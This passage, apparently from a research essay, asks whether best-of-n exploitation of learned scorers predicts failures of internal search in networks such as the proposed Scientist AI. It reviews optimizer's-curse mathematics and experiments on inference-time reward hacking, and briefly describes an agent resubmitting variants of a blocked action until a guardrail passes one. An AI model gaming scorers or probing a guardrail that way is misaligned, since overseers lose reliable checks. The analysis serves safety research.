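# Whether exploits found by explicit search predict failures of hypothesis search inside neural networks

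## The question and the systems it concerns

A computer can look for an explanation of some data by comparing many candidates. For example, a program might sample 1,000 explanations from a language model, have a second network trained to rate explanations score each one, and keep the highest-rated. A single network can also produce an explanation from the data in one pass, without a separate program to generate and compare candidates.

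Researchers know a fair amount about how the program fails, but less about how the single-pass network does. The program's rating network makes mistakes, and keeping the top-rated of 1,000 candidates tends to select those mistakes, so the program often returns an explanation that is rated far too highly. Training may have produced a similar process inside the single-pass network, which would generate several explanations, rate them and pass on the highest-rated one. If so, the program's failures help predict the network's. Otherwise, the network's mistakes have other causes, and the program's failures are of little use in predicting them.

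The question matters in practice because of a design called the Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed it as a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own, and the research organisation LawZero is now working on it. The design relies on networks that propose hypotheses and estimate their probabilities. One intended use is to block dangerous actions by other AI systems, and a guardrail that favoured a hypothesis only because a network overrated it would have a serious fault.

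### Proposers, scorers and search

The proposer is the part of a system that generates candidates, such as the language model that supplies the 1,000 explanations in the program above. The scorer is the learned part that rates the candidates. It can be a reward model trained on people's preferences between answers, a verifier that estimates whether a step in a proof holds, or a value function that estimates the chance of winning from a chess position.

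Explicit search is a procedure outside the network, written in code, that generates many candidates at run time and selects among them by score. Its simplest form is best-of-n, which draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, so the opening example is best-of-1,000. Internal search would be the same process within one network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it handles an input. For example, a chess network would be doing internal search if its activations represented several possible moves, with some estimate of where each leads, and its output was the best-rated move. This would be true even though nobody programmed the network to search and an observer would see only the move.

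Ratings need a standard of correctness, and for hypotheses the usual one is the posterior: the probabilities of the hypotheses after prior probabilities have been updated on the data by Bayes' rule,

$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(h)\,P(d \mid h)}{\sum_{h'} P(h')\,P(d \mid h')}.$$

Here $P(h)$ is the prior probability of hypothesis $h$, and $P(d \mid h)$ is its likelihood, the probability of the data $d$ if $h$ is true. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a lawn is wet in the morning and only three things can wet it overnight, never two at once: rain (prior probability 0.2), a sprinkler (0.1) and a burst pipe (0.001). If they leave the grass wet with probability 0.9, 0.8 and 1 respectively, the products of prior and likelihood are 0.18, 0.08 and 0.001. Dividing each product by their sum gives a posterior of about 69% for rain, 31% for the sprinkler and 0.4% for the pipe.

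With three causes, the sum in the denominator is easy to compute. Bengio and colleagues, who use wet grass as their example, point out that a realistic version has to cover every combination of weather and every unstated possibility, so the number of terms grows exponentially. Amortization gets around this by training a network once, on many cases, to output directly what would otherwise need a fresh search or inference for each input. The heavy computation happens during training, and each new case then takes one pass through the network.

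Suppose a learned scorer now estimates the product of prior and likelihood. It is right about rain and the sprinkler but returns 0.2 for the burst pipe instead of the correct 0.001. A program that keeps the top-scoring candidate will answer "burst pipe" whenever the proposer has suggested one. An exploit is the selection of a candidate because the scorer overrates it. Exploits become more frequent as the program draws more candidates. If the proposer suggests a burst pipe once in 1,000 draws, a program that draws ten candidates will draw it in about 1% of runs, and a program that draws 1,000 will draw it in about 63%. Optimization strength is how far selection moves the output distribution away from the proposer's. Researchers measure it by the number of candidates compared or by KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

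A network can also make a generalization error, which is a wrong output on an unfamiliar input that doesn't result from selection among candidates. For example, a network that has learned only from lawns in rainy towns may answer "rain" for a wet lawn in a desert, because nothing in its training pointed to another answer.

### Why the two errors can look alike

Suppose the single-pass network answers "burst pipe" for an ordinary wet lawn. Either of two processes could produce that answer from the same input. The network's activations may have represented the rain, the sprinkler and the pipe, with some internal rating mistakenly ranking the pipe highest. Or the description of the lawn may have resembled training examples about plumbing, leading the network to give that answer without representing any alternatives.

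An engineer could settle the matter quickly for the program by reading its log of discarded candidates, rerunning the search with ten draws instead of 1,000, or swapping in another scorer to see whether the pipe still scores highest. A single forward pass through a network produces no such log and has no adjustable number of draws, so an investigator has to examine the activations or rely on indirect signs.

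The two kinds of error can also overlap. The inflated 0.2 for the burst pipe may well be a generalization error by the scorer, which was trained on few examples of burst pipes. The program's answer is an exploit because selection has turned a rare mistake into the system's usual output.

The distinction between exploits and generalization errors still matters because they respond differently to more computing power. Exploits should become more common as search gets stronger, at least while the proposer can reach candidates that the scorer overrates. Generalization errors have no such link to the number of candidates. Bengio and colleagues expect the Scientist AI to become more accurate with more computing power, since its training objective has a single optimum, which is the correct probabilities. This is consistent with the bad record of explicit search, because their computing power goes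 into training the network, while explicit search uses it to compare candidates against a fixed scorer. If the network searches internally, however, more training might both improve its ratings and strengthen its search, and it is hard to say in advance which effect would be larger.

### The Scientist AI design

The two main parts of the 2025 version of the system are a world model, which generates theories, and an inference machine, which answers queries. Each sample from the world model describes part of a causal model, consisting of some statements about the world and the direct causal links between them. The inference machine is a neural network that takes a question and returns the probability of an answer.

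The world model should generate theories in proportion to their posterior probability. A theory's prior probability falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write it down. Under the usual convention that each extra bit halves the prior, a theory ten bits longer than another must make the data about 1,000 times as probable to have the same posterior probability. To answer a question, the system should average the predictions of all the theories, weighted by their posterior probability. When two theories explain the data equally well and only one implies that an action does harm, the answer should reflect both.

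A scorer's mistakes distort the result less when a system averages over hypotheses than when it keeps only the top-scoring one. In the wet-grass example, weighting the three causes by the faulty scores would give the burst pipe about 43% of the weight and leave the rest to rain and the sprinkler. That is still a bad answer, since the correct figure for the burst pipe is 0.4%, but best-of-n gives the burst pipe all the weight once the proposer has suggested it.

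No computer can carry out the full average over theories, so Bengio and colleagues amortize it by training the inference machine on synthetic data from the world model, and on real data where that helps. They prefer this to Markov chain Monte Carlo methods, which move from one hypothesis to another and start over for each question, because those methods can be very slow and inaccurate. Their 2025 design already allowed for more than a single pass, with extra computation at run time that they compare to the tree search in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and to the written-out reasoning of recent language models.

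Scoring a theory requires the likelihood of the data under that theory, but a theory of realistic scope leaves so much unstated that this likelihood cannot be calculated exactly. Bengio and colleagues therefore allow the inference machine to estimate it. This would create a loop, because the inference machine learns from the world model's theories and would also help determine which theories the world model generates.

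They consider the errors this arrangement brings, mainly ratings that are too low. When inference under a theory takes a lot of computation, they expect the inference machine to underestimate the theory's likelihood. For large molecules, the system would then favor the approximations of chemistry over the equations of quantum physics, much as human scientists do. This is only partly reassuring about exploits, which need ratings that are too high. Posterior probabilities must sum to one, so a system that underrates one theory gives its rivals more weight than they deserve. Elsewhere in the paper, they raise the worry about exploits in planning, where optimizing a policy against an overconfident world model can find "false treasures" that exist only in the model. They propose a world model that properly represents its own uncertainty as the remedy.

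*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Bayesian target but arranges the system's components differently. The central component is the Predictor, a network that takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. In the example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor returns 0.05 for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

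The training data first goes through a step called contextualization, which records measurements, proofs and the results of executed code as facts, and nearly everything else as an act of communication by some source. If a web page claims the Earth is flat, the data records as fact only that its author wrote this. Whether the Earth is flat remains a latent variable, which is never recorded as fact and which the Predictor has to estimate from all the evidence.

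The Explainer is the second learned part. For a given query, it samples a small set of latent statements that might help explain it, sometimes with a structure showing which statements depend on which, and the Predictor then evaluates them. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a device for computational efficiency and not an independent source of truth, since it decides only which statements are considered. If the query involves somebody's claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among its latent statements.

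The Predictor can therefore answer along two routes. It can return a probability directly, or it can average over statements from the Explainer. Take a mathematical conjecture $y$ and a proof sketch $z$, again with invented numbers. If the Predictor gives the sketch a 0.7 chance of being sound, the conjecture a 0.95 chance if the sketch is sound and a 0.3 chance if it is not, the averaged answer is $0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.3$, or about 0.76. A direct answer of 0.5 would clash with it. *Latent Coherence* (2026) identifies agreement between the routes with the law of total probability,

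$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z),$$

and notes that a predictor which violates the law gives answers that depend on how one breaks a question down. (Its own experiments concern ordinary frontier language models, which have had no Scientist AI training.) Agreement is a weaker property than accuracy, because the Predictor supplies every number on both routes. If it overrates the sketch, and its direct answer leans on the same mistake, the two routes can agree perfectly on a wrong figure.

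In search terms, the Explainer is a proposer and the Predictor is a scorer. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, call the same two parts the generator and the estimator. They hold the generator to a lower safety standard, reasoning that a misleading argument does no harm as long as the estimator evaluates it neutrally. They compare the pair to the provers and verifiers of complexity theory, where a limited verifier can use advice from a powerful prover without trusting it. The comparison is somewhat too favorable to the estimator, because mathematicians can prove that a well-designed verifier will rarely accept a false claim, whatever the prover sends, while a learned estimator comes with no such proof. It can have no stake in the answer and still misjudge an unusual argument.

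How such arguments might arise depends on what the proposer learns to produce. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest training it to produce short explanations that reduce uncertainty about the answer. This is a sensible aim, but such training could also favour explanations that make a network confident without making it correct.

Nobody can yet check any of this on the actual system. The 2026 paper specifies requirements and reports no trained system. Bengio and colleagues describe what contextualization must achieve but don't give a complete algorithm, and they leave empirical validation to future work. Their safety theorem bounds the chance that training yields a dangerous Predictor, even if an optimizer has formed inside it, but the theorem depends on assumptions about how training behaves. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way, with tests of each component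 at increasing scales. For now, the evidence has to come from other systems that share some of the design's features.

### Three places where ranking can happen

Search is easiest to study when it runs in the code around the network, as it does in best-of-n, which ranks candidates, and in a tree search that uses a network to rate positions. Every candidate and score is recorded, and the experimenter chooses how many candidates to compare. Of the three places, this is the only one that the explicit-search experiments tested directly. The central experiments used a frozen scorer, which stays fixed while candidates are compared.

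The Scientist AI also does this kind of ranking, in what Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold, the code that calls the Predictor and decides what to release. The scaffold withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set threshold. It may also have to choose among forecasts. For example, a published price forecast can move the market, so there may be more than one figure that would come true if published, and the scaffold may choose the one with the lowest predicted harm. That is explicit search against a learned scorer, so the experimental results apply to it almost directly. Choosing among a handful of forecasts is weak selection, but an AI agent that kept resubmitting variants of a blocked action until the guardrail passed one would be applying much stronger selection.

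A trained scorer can also rank candidates from a trained proposer, as the Predictor does for the Explainer. The Explainer samples candidates, the Predictor evaluates them, and the system averages the results, so it need not discard low-rated candidates at run time. Selection can happen earlier, during training, if each update makes the proposer more likely to generate what the scorer has rated well. After enough updates, the proposer may produce an overrated candidate on its first attempt, with no search left to observe. The explicit-search results bear on this case indirectly. The scorer's errors may be the same, but selection for candidates that exploit them builds up over training. If the proposer and scorer train together, the scorer may also correct an error before the proposer has learned to rely on it.

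The last place search could happen is inside the activations of a single network, for example when the Predictor answers directly or when the inference machine does in the 2025 design. No experimenter set the number of candidates there, and there may be none, since a network can reach good answers through a large stock of learned associations. An explicit-search experiment could be relevant to such a network only if the network ranks candidates internally, considers enough of them to matter, and reaches the ones it rates incorrectly.

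## What the mathematics of selection predicts

Picking the highest-rated candidate follows the same arithmetic whether the picking happens in code or in a network's activations. Write the score of candidate $i$ as

$$S_i = V_i + X_i,$$

where $V_i$ is its true value and $X_i$ is the scorer's error. For an answer, $V_i$ could be its quality as a careful judge would rate it. For a hypothesis, the logarithm of prior times likelihood is more convenient, because an overestimated likelihood then simply adds to the score.

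### The optimizer's curse

Take a scorer with no overall bias, so that its error on any given candidate averages zero. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the winning candidate's score will still be too high on average. The proof is short, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets it out in one line. Let $a$ be the candidate with the highest score and $b$ the one with the highest true value. Then

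$$S_a - V_a \;\ge\; S_a - V_b \;\ge\; S_b - V_b.$$

The left inequality holds because no candidate is worth more than $b$, and the right one because no candidate scores higher than $a$. The true values alone determine which candidate is $b$, so its error averages zero. The winner's error therefore averages at least zero, and in practice more than zero, because errors usually affect which candidate wins.

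The size of the effect depends on the number of candidates and how much they differ. With three equally good candidates and independent Gaussian errors, the winner's score is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error. With ten candidates, the average is 1.54. Real differences between candidates reduce the overstatement. For three candidates whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54. Smith and Winkler first published this figure as 0.22 because of a mistake in their simulation, which they fixed in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007).

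Errors that all the candidates share do less harm, because only errors that favor one candidate over another can produce an exploit. A scorer that overrates rain, sprinkler and burst pipe by the same factor still ranks them correctly, and the factor cancels when Bayes' rule divides by the total.

Now let the candidates vary in true value, with true values and errors both Gaussian, independent and of equal variance. A candidate with score $s$ then has an average true value of

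$$E[V \mid S = s] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}\, s = \frac{s}{2}.$$

The best-scoring of ten candidates has an average score of about 2.2, measured in standard deviations of true value, of which 1.1 is true value and 1.1 is error. For the best of 1,000, the average score is 4.6, with 2.3 from each. A stronger search therefore finds better candidates on average, but the overstatement of their value grows just as fast. This is tolerable if a system only has to produce a good answer. It's more serious if the system has to estimate how likely a hypothesis is, because the inflated score is then its output.

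Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as noisy evidence and combine it with a prior. In the example above, this halves every score, which removes the overstatement but leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking changes only if the scorer is more reliable on some candidates than on others. A commenter on lukeprog's forum post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated this with ten labeled boxes of gold coins. One box was labeled 50, and that label was exact. The labels on the other nine ranged from 36 to 60 and could be wrong by up to about 20 coins. Each of those nine boxes held 45 coins, so choosing the box with the highest label would have yielded 45 coins instead of 50.

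Ben-Haim asks where the prior and the error distribution would come from. A learned scorer can get them from training data. If it is trained on enough of the proposer's output to minimize squared error against the true values, its best prediction for a candidate is the average true value of all the candidates it can't distinguish from that one. That average already includes the correction, so the top score among candidates from the same proposer doesn't overstate the true value on average. The exact probabilities that the Scientist AI aims for would have this property too. But the protection can fail once the proposer changes, and it depends on how well the scorer fits the top of its range, where it has the fewest training examples.

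### Light and heavy error tails

The frequency of very large errors matters more than the typical error size. A heavy-tailed distribution has a tail that falls off more slowly than any exponential, so a single enormous value is not very surprising.

For example, suppose half the candidates are worth 1 and the other half −1. A candidate that scores 5 is either a good one with an error of 4 or a bad one with an error of 6. The odds that it is good are the probability density of an error of 4 divided by that of an error of 6. The table gives these odds for three error distributions.

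| Distribution of errors | Odds of "good" at a score of 5 | Odds of "good" at a score of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | about 22,000 to 1 | more than 10⁴³ to 1 |
| Laplace (exponential tails), scale 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 |
| Power law, density falling with the fourth power | 5.1 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |

With Gaussian errors, a higher score is always better evidence that a candidate is good. With Laplace errors the evidence stops improving, and with power-law errors it gets worse, because at a score of 50 an error of 51 (a true value of −1) is almost as likely as an error of 49 (a true value of 1). *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) finds the same pattern for best-of-n. The selected candidate can keep improving as n grows if errors are Gaussian, plateaus if they are Laplace, and returns to the average of an unselected candidate if they are heavy-tailed.

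*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved general versions of the two extreme cases. It models selection as keeping every candidate whose score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold has much the same effect as drawing more candidates. Both results assume that the errors are independent of true value. If the errors are heavy-tailed, and sufficiently heavier in the tail than the true values, the average true value of the survivors falls back to that of the whole population as the threshold rises. If the errors have a tail lighter than any exponential, the average rises without limit, provided that true value has no upper limit.

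Independence is the weak point of the reassuring result. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which true values follow a standard Gaussian and the scorer makes errors, also Gaussian, only on mediocre candidates with true values between −1 and 1. A score of 10 could then come from an excellent candidate rated correctly or from a mediocre one with a large error. Excellent candidates of that quality are so rare that it almost always comes from a mediocre one. The survivors' average true value stops rising, even though every error distribution involved is light-tailed. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0. It looks closer to 1, since Gaussian errors favor the top of the mediocre range, but the point stands.)

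Correct and incorrect answers to a math problem can differ in the same way. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano and Ishibashi, 2026) compares the highest-scoring correct answers with the highest-scoring incorrect ones, and shows that the top-scoring answer can be incorrect even when incorrect answers score lower on average, if their scores vary enough. As an invented example, suppose correct answers have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while incorrect answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Given one of each, the correct answer scores higher about 67% of the time. Given 500 of each, the top-scoring answer is incorrect more than 99% of the time. A test that compares answers in pairs would rate this scorer as fairly good and miss this failure.

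It isn't clear how often real scorers are this bad. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of random or model-written texts and found mostly light tails. They also used an optimizer to search for extreme scores, but it found only modest ones. This is some evidence against heavy tails, though 16,000 samples of ordinary text are too few to show much about an error that occurs once in a million. Earlier experiments had still found that true quality fell under strong selection, and Kwa and colleagues suspect this happened because error and true value are dependent. Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-n can decline only if average true reward starts to fall as scores approach the top of the range. In their tests on real candidates this was rare, and every case came from code generation.

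The Predictor's probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so their errors can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, but the Predictor can still give a false statement a probability of 0.99. Estimated log-likelihoods, which a system might use to rank whole theories, have no lower limit, so their errors can be very large.

### Measuring the strength of selection

Researchers often plot the quality of best-of-n answers against KL divergence from the proposer. The usual formula is

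$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

If a fraction $u$ of the proposer's outputs score below a given output, best-of-n makes that output $n u^{n-1}$ times as likely as before. The logarithm of this ratio, averaged over the winners, is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. This is 1.4 for $n = 10$, 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$ and 12.8 for $n = 1{,}000{,}000$. Once $n$ is large, each tenfold increase in candidates therefore adds only about 2.3.

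Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that the formula is an upper bound on the divergence. It's nearly exact when the proposer is unlikely to produce the same output twice in $n$ draws, as with long texts, but it can be far too high when there are few possible outputs. If the proposer chooses between two equally likely answers, the true divergence cannot exceed $\log 2$, or about 0.69, however many candidates the program draws. A search among rain, sprinkler and burst pipe is closer to the two-answer case, so the formula would greatly exaggerate how far 1,000 draws had moved the output.

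KL divergence also doesn't measure where the distribution has moved, so a small divergence doesn't rule out exploits. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, a trained model can reach an arbitrarily high score with almost no divergence from its starting point, by producing a hugely overrated output slightly more often.

Recent theory has asked how much quality an imperfect scorer costs. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure this by regret, the gap in true reward between the output and that of a better policy used for comparison. They prove that for any selection method there are cases in which

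$$\text{regret} \ge \tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $\varepsilon^2$ is the scorer's average squared error over the proposer's outputs, and $C$ measures how rarely the proposer produces what the better policy would. If the better policy always gives one particular answer, $C$ is 1 divided by the proposer's probability of giving that answer. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a typical scorer error of 0.01, the bound is 0.025 if the proposer finds the best answer once in 100 tries and 0.25 if it finds it once in 10,000. The bound grows as good answers become rarer because the scorer's average accuracy guarantees very little about its accuracy on such rare candidates.

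Huang and colleagues also show that best-of-n can match the best achievable regret if $n$ is well chosen and the proposer covers good answers thoroughly, but performance gets worse once $n$ passes a critical value. Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, penalizes outputs that the proposer would rarely produce and doesn't get worse with more candidates. So the decline comes from how best-of-n uses an imperfect scorer, not from the imperfection alone. A network that has learned some internal ranking may use a rule closer to either method.

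### Rare errors and selection during training

A scorer can have a low average error and still make rare, large mistakes. If it overrates one proposal in 100,000 by the full width of the reward scale and scores the rest correctly, its average squared error is only 0.00001, so it would look excellent in almost any test.

A search over 8 candidates will include the overrated proposal about 0.008% of the time. With 1,000 candidates the figure is 1%, and with a million it is above 99.99%. If a network could compare at most 8 candidates internally, the error would seem safe to ignore.

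That conclusion assumes the proposer stays the same. If training raises the frequency of the overrated proposal to 10%, a search over 8 candidates will include it 57% of the time, and the network will produce it 10% of the time without any search. This shift in frequency is small by the divergence measure. Moving one proposal from 0.001% to 10% while scaling down everything else gives a KL divergence of about 0.83, less than the 1.2 that the formula gives for a single best-of-8 search.

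Training can produce such a change through weak selection repeated many times. Imagine that a developer runs best-of-8, trains the proposer to reproduce the winners exactly, and repeats the procedure with the same scorer. Each round multiplies the frequency of a rare overrated proposal by almost eight:

$$0.001\% \to 0.008\% \to 0.064\% \to 0.51\% \to 4.0\% \to 28\%.$$

Five rounds have the same effect as one search over $8^5$, or 32,768, candidates. Developers use a version of this procedure. Beirami and colleagues note that Meta trained Llama 2 on best-of-n outputs, and they cite several later methods for training a model to imitate best-of-n directly.

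The calculation is idealized, since real training uses a limited number of samples and may never draw the rare proposal. With 1,000 searches over 8 candidates each in the first round, the chance that it appears at all is only about 8%. However, a network can learn a general habit, such as writing confidently, from many mildly overrated examples, and that habit may lead it to the grossly overrated ones. In either case, the number of candidates compared at run time measures only part of the selection pressure.

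### Taking the maximum or sampling from the posterior

Averaging over hypotheses, as the Scientist AI is meant to do, softened the burst-pipe error in the wet-grass example. To see how far this protection goes, let a hypothesis have a correct posterior probability $p$, and let the scorer overestimate its likelihood by a factor $k$ while rating all the others correctly. Its share of the posterior becomes

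$$\frac{kp}{1 - p + kp}.$$

If $p$ is one in a million, a 1,000-fold overestimate raises the bad hypothesis's share of the posterior to only 0.1%. If the strongest rival has a correct probability of 20%, the bad hypothesis gets the top score once the overestimate $k$ passes 200,000. A search for the maximum then returns it every time it is available, even though its share of the posterior is still about 17%. Sampling or averaging therefore limits the damage over a wide range of errors.

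A low prior probability doesn't rule out a hypothesis if the scorer overestimates its likelihood by enough. A hypothesis with a prior probability of one in a million and an average true likelihood should have a posterior probability of one in a million. If the scorer overestimates its likelihood ten-million-fold, its posterior probability rises to about 91%. Small errors in the same direction can produce an error this large, because likelihoods multiply across observations. Overestimating the probability of each of 100 observations by about 17.5% is enough.

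A system could instead average over a limited number of proposals, such as 1,000 hypotheses drawn from the prior, weighting each by its estimated likelihood. In 99.9% of cases, the bad hypothesis is not among them and doesn't affect the answer. In the remaining 0.1%, it outweighs the other 999 combined by about 10,000 to 1 and almost entirely determines the answer. As in best-of-n, drawing more proposals makes the bad hypothesis more likely to appear, until its weight in the average settles at the 91% that the faulty scorer implies. The Explainer is meant to propose relevant statements rather than random ones, so the bad hypothesis could be much rarer or much more common among its proposals.

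*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) studies soft best-of-n, a method between these two extremes. It draws $n$ candidates and picks one at random with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta S_i)$. Setting $\beta$ to zero ignores the scores, and a very large $\beta$ gives ordinary best-of-n. If the proposer draws from the prior, the score is the log-likelihood and $\beta$ is 1, the procedure approaches posterior sampling as $n$ grows. The paper derives an upper bound on regret that depends on the scorer's worst error for ordinary best-of-n, and on a weighted average of its errors for the soft version. An upper bound can't prove that ordinary best-of-n does worse, but this one fits the examples above, in which a single bad rating can decide the outcome.

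### When the results apply to a network

None of this arithmetic requires the search to be written in code. It applies to a trained network as well, under three conditions.

The optimizer's curse applies only if the network, or the training process that shaped it, ranks multiple candidates. If neither does, the network's mistakes are generalization errors. Two candidates are enough to produce some of the effect. When both are equally good, the selected one is overestimated by an average of about 0.56 standard deviations of the error.

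The proposer must also generate candidates that the scorer overrates. If it never does, selection cannot exploit the scorer's errors, however bad the scorer is. If such candidates make up one in 100,000 proposals, an internal search over 8 candidates will almost never include one, though training can make them more common.

The final condition is that nothing corrects the error before it determines the output. Developers can retrain the scorer on the candidates that win, so that an overrated one loses its advantage. A proof checker or an experiment can reject a false hypothesis whatever its score, and averaging can keep a moderately overrated one from deciding the answer. Freezing the scorer rules out retraining, so it is simplest to watch exploits develop in experiments with a frozen scorer.

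## Experiments with explicit search against a frozen scorer

Math problems suit these experiments because each has a known answer, so an experimenter can let a learned scorer guide the search and then check the result without relying on that scorer.

### Guided search in mathematics

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared guided search with plain repeated sampling. Their proposers were two 7-billion-parameter language models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, which they trained further on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition-level problems). The scorers started as copies of the proposers. One type, the outcome value model, learned to estimate the chance that a partial solution would end in the right answer. The other, the process reward model, learned to estimate whether each step was correct.

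The search builds solutions one step at a time. To return 8 solutions, the program has the proposer write 64 candidate first steps and keeps the 8 with the highest scores. The proposer then continues each of those in 8 ways, and the program keeps the 8 highest-scoring of the resulting 64. This repeats until the solutions are complete. Repeated sampling draws 8 complete solutions independently, with no scorer. Yu and colleagues measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one returned solution has the correct final answer.

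When each method returned one solution, search was well ahead of repeated sampling. On GSM8K, the process reward model raised coverage by more than 20 percentage points, but repeated sampling had overtaken search by 16 solutions and led by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, search with the outcome value model lost its advantage at 4 solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32.

The reversal was larger on harder problems, where correct solutions are rare and search was meant to help most. With DeepSeekMath and the outcome value model, search at 32 solutions trailed by 3.1 points on the easiest level of MATH and by 23.9 on the hardest. When the training data left out the hardest level, the gap on that level grew to 32.8 points, and search's advantage at one solution shrank to 1.2.

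Coverage favors repeated sampling because it gives full credit for one correct solution among 32, even if nobody can tell which one is correct. Guided search also returns solutions that share their early steps, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Guided search can therefore fall behind repeated sampling without getting worse. A better test of selection kept the number of returned solutions at 8 and increased the number of candidates at each step. This strengthened selection without changing the number of chances to be right, and coverage stayed flat or fell.

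To find the cause, Yu and colleagues examined the searches that found no correct solution. They had the proposer finish each partial solution several times (4 on GSM8K, 16 on MATH) and counted it as valid if any attempt reached the right answer. They attributed a failure to generation if the proposer produced no valid candidate at some step, and to selection if it produced valid candidates but the program discarded them all. For the outcome value model, selection accounted for 77% to 89% of failures across six combinations of model and problem set. The check is rough, since a flawed partial solution counts as valid if the proposer recovers from the flaw even once, but the margin is wide.

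As the number of candidate first steps increased to 256, a perfect selector would have kept a valid step on more problems, but the learned scorers improved only slightly, leveled off or got worse.

Yu and colleagues replaced strict ranking with a random draw that favored high scores to an adjustable degree. Every setting they tried kept a valid candidate more often than strict ranking did. On the held-out hardest problems, the gain was 5.3 points when the draw followed the scores most closely and 11.2 points when it was closest to uniform. Strict ranking therefore seems to have done worse than a random draw on the harder problems. Scores that merely carried little information would lose valid candidates about as often as a random draw, so either the scorer gave top scores disproportionately to bad candidates, or the top-scoring candidates were so alike that they failed together. The second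 problem would hurt coverage much more than it would hurt a system that returns a single answer.

### Choosing a single answer

Most systems have to return one answer. One way to choose it is to rank complete solutions with a trained verifier, a method that goes back at least to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe et al., 2021). That paper also introduced GSM8K, which later researchers have used to test the limits of this kind of ranking.

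In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) ran best-of-n with up to 512 candidates. Their proposer was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and their main scorer was OASST, an open reward model trained on human preferences. They again measured accuracy against the known answers. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 candidates. It fell from 11.5% to 8.5% on a sample of MATH problems, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks from outside mathematics.

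In one of their examples, the task is to find the difference between the amounts of laundry Raymond and David do. Sarah does 400 pounds, four times as much as David and twice as much as Raymond, so the answer is 100. The highest-scoring of 1,000 solutions used numbered steps but calculated Raymond's amount as half of David's instead of half of Sarah's, and arrived at 50. Its length and orderly layout apparently raised its score more than the mistake lowered it.

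Yu, Wu and Block tested a penalty for unusual answers. They trained a small network to predict the scorer's internal features on ordinary answers, then subtracted its prediction error from the score, since a large error suggests that an answer is unlike the training answers. With this penalty, accuracy on GSM8K at 512 candidates was 81.1%. On BigBench-Hard, the penalty worked best when they ignored the scorer and chose answers by the penalty alone. Accuracy at 512 candidates was then 22.1%, compared with 1.7% using the scorer alone. Both methods chose from the proposer's answers, so the scorer's ranking caused the collapse, not a shortage of correct answers. Formatting may explain part of the collapse, however, because the winning laundry solution also left out the required final line, and the penalty favored answers that included it.

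Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state a theorem that average true reward under best-of-n has at most one turning point as n grows, so a decline that follows a rise would continue. This seems too strong. Suppose an answer is good if its score falls in the top 10% but outside the top 1%, or in the top 0.01%, and bad otherwise. Best-of-25 then returns a good answer 71% of the time, best-of-500 about 6% of the time, and best-of-100,000 nearly always. The theorem needs to restrict how true quality varies with the score. A single peak may well be typical with a realistic scorer, but it isn't guaranteed.

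Khalaf and colleagues trained very small scorers, with 44 million parameters, to imitate a larger reward model that stood in for the truth, following the design Gao, Schulman and Hilton used for their earlier best-of-n curves. They had 12,600 responses to each prompt, and in some runs true reward rose and then collapsed. They also built an artificial scorer that was wrong only about the top few percent of responses. When it misjudged the top 5%, best-of-n did worse than a softer selection rule from about 50 candidates onward.

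A scorer that nobody trained, such as a set of unit tests, can also have this problem. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had language models write programs until one passed a set of unit tests, then ran a much larger hidden set of tests on that program. More attempts could not eliminate faulty programs that passed the unit tests. For example, suppose a model writes a correct program in 1% of attempts and a faulty program that passes in 2%. The first program to pass will be correct only a third of the time, however many attempts the model is allowed.

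If a faulty program does no harm, more attempts are still worthwhile, because succeeding a third of the time is better than never succeeding. Stroebl and colleagues penalized faulty programs and found that the best number of attempts was often below 10, and could be zero for weak models, even when they did not penalize computation. Weaker models also produced more false passes on the same tests, so how often search exploits a scorer depends on the proposer as well as the scorer. Formal proof was the exception, because a proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so more attempts can only help.

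### Exact search in machine translation

The experiments so far used a separate scorer. In machine translation, a single network can both generate translations and score them. It generates a translation one word at a time, and the product of the word probabilities is the translation's score. This is closer to the Scientist AI, which should also rate hypotheses by probabilities that a network has learned.

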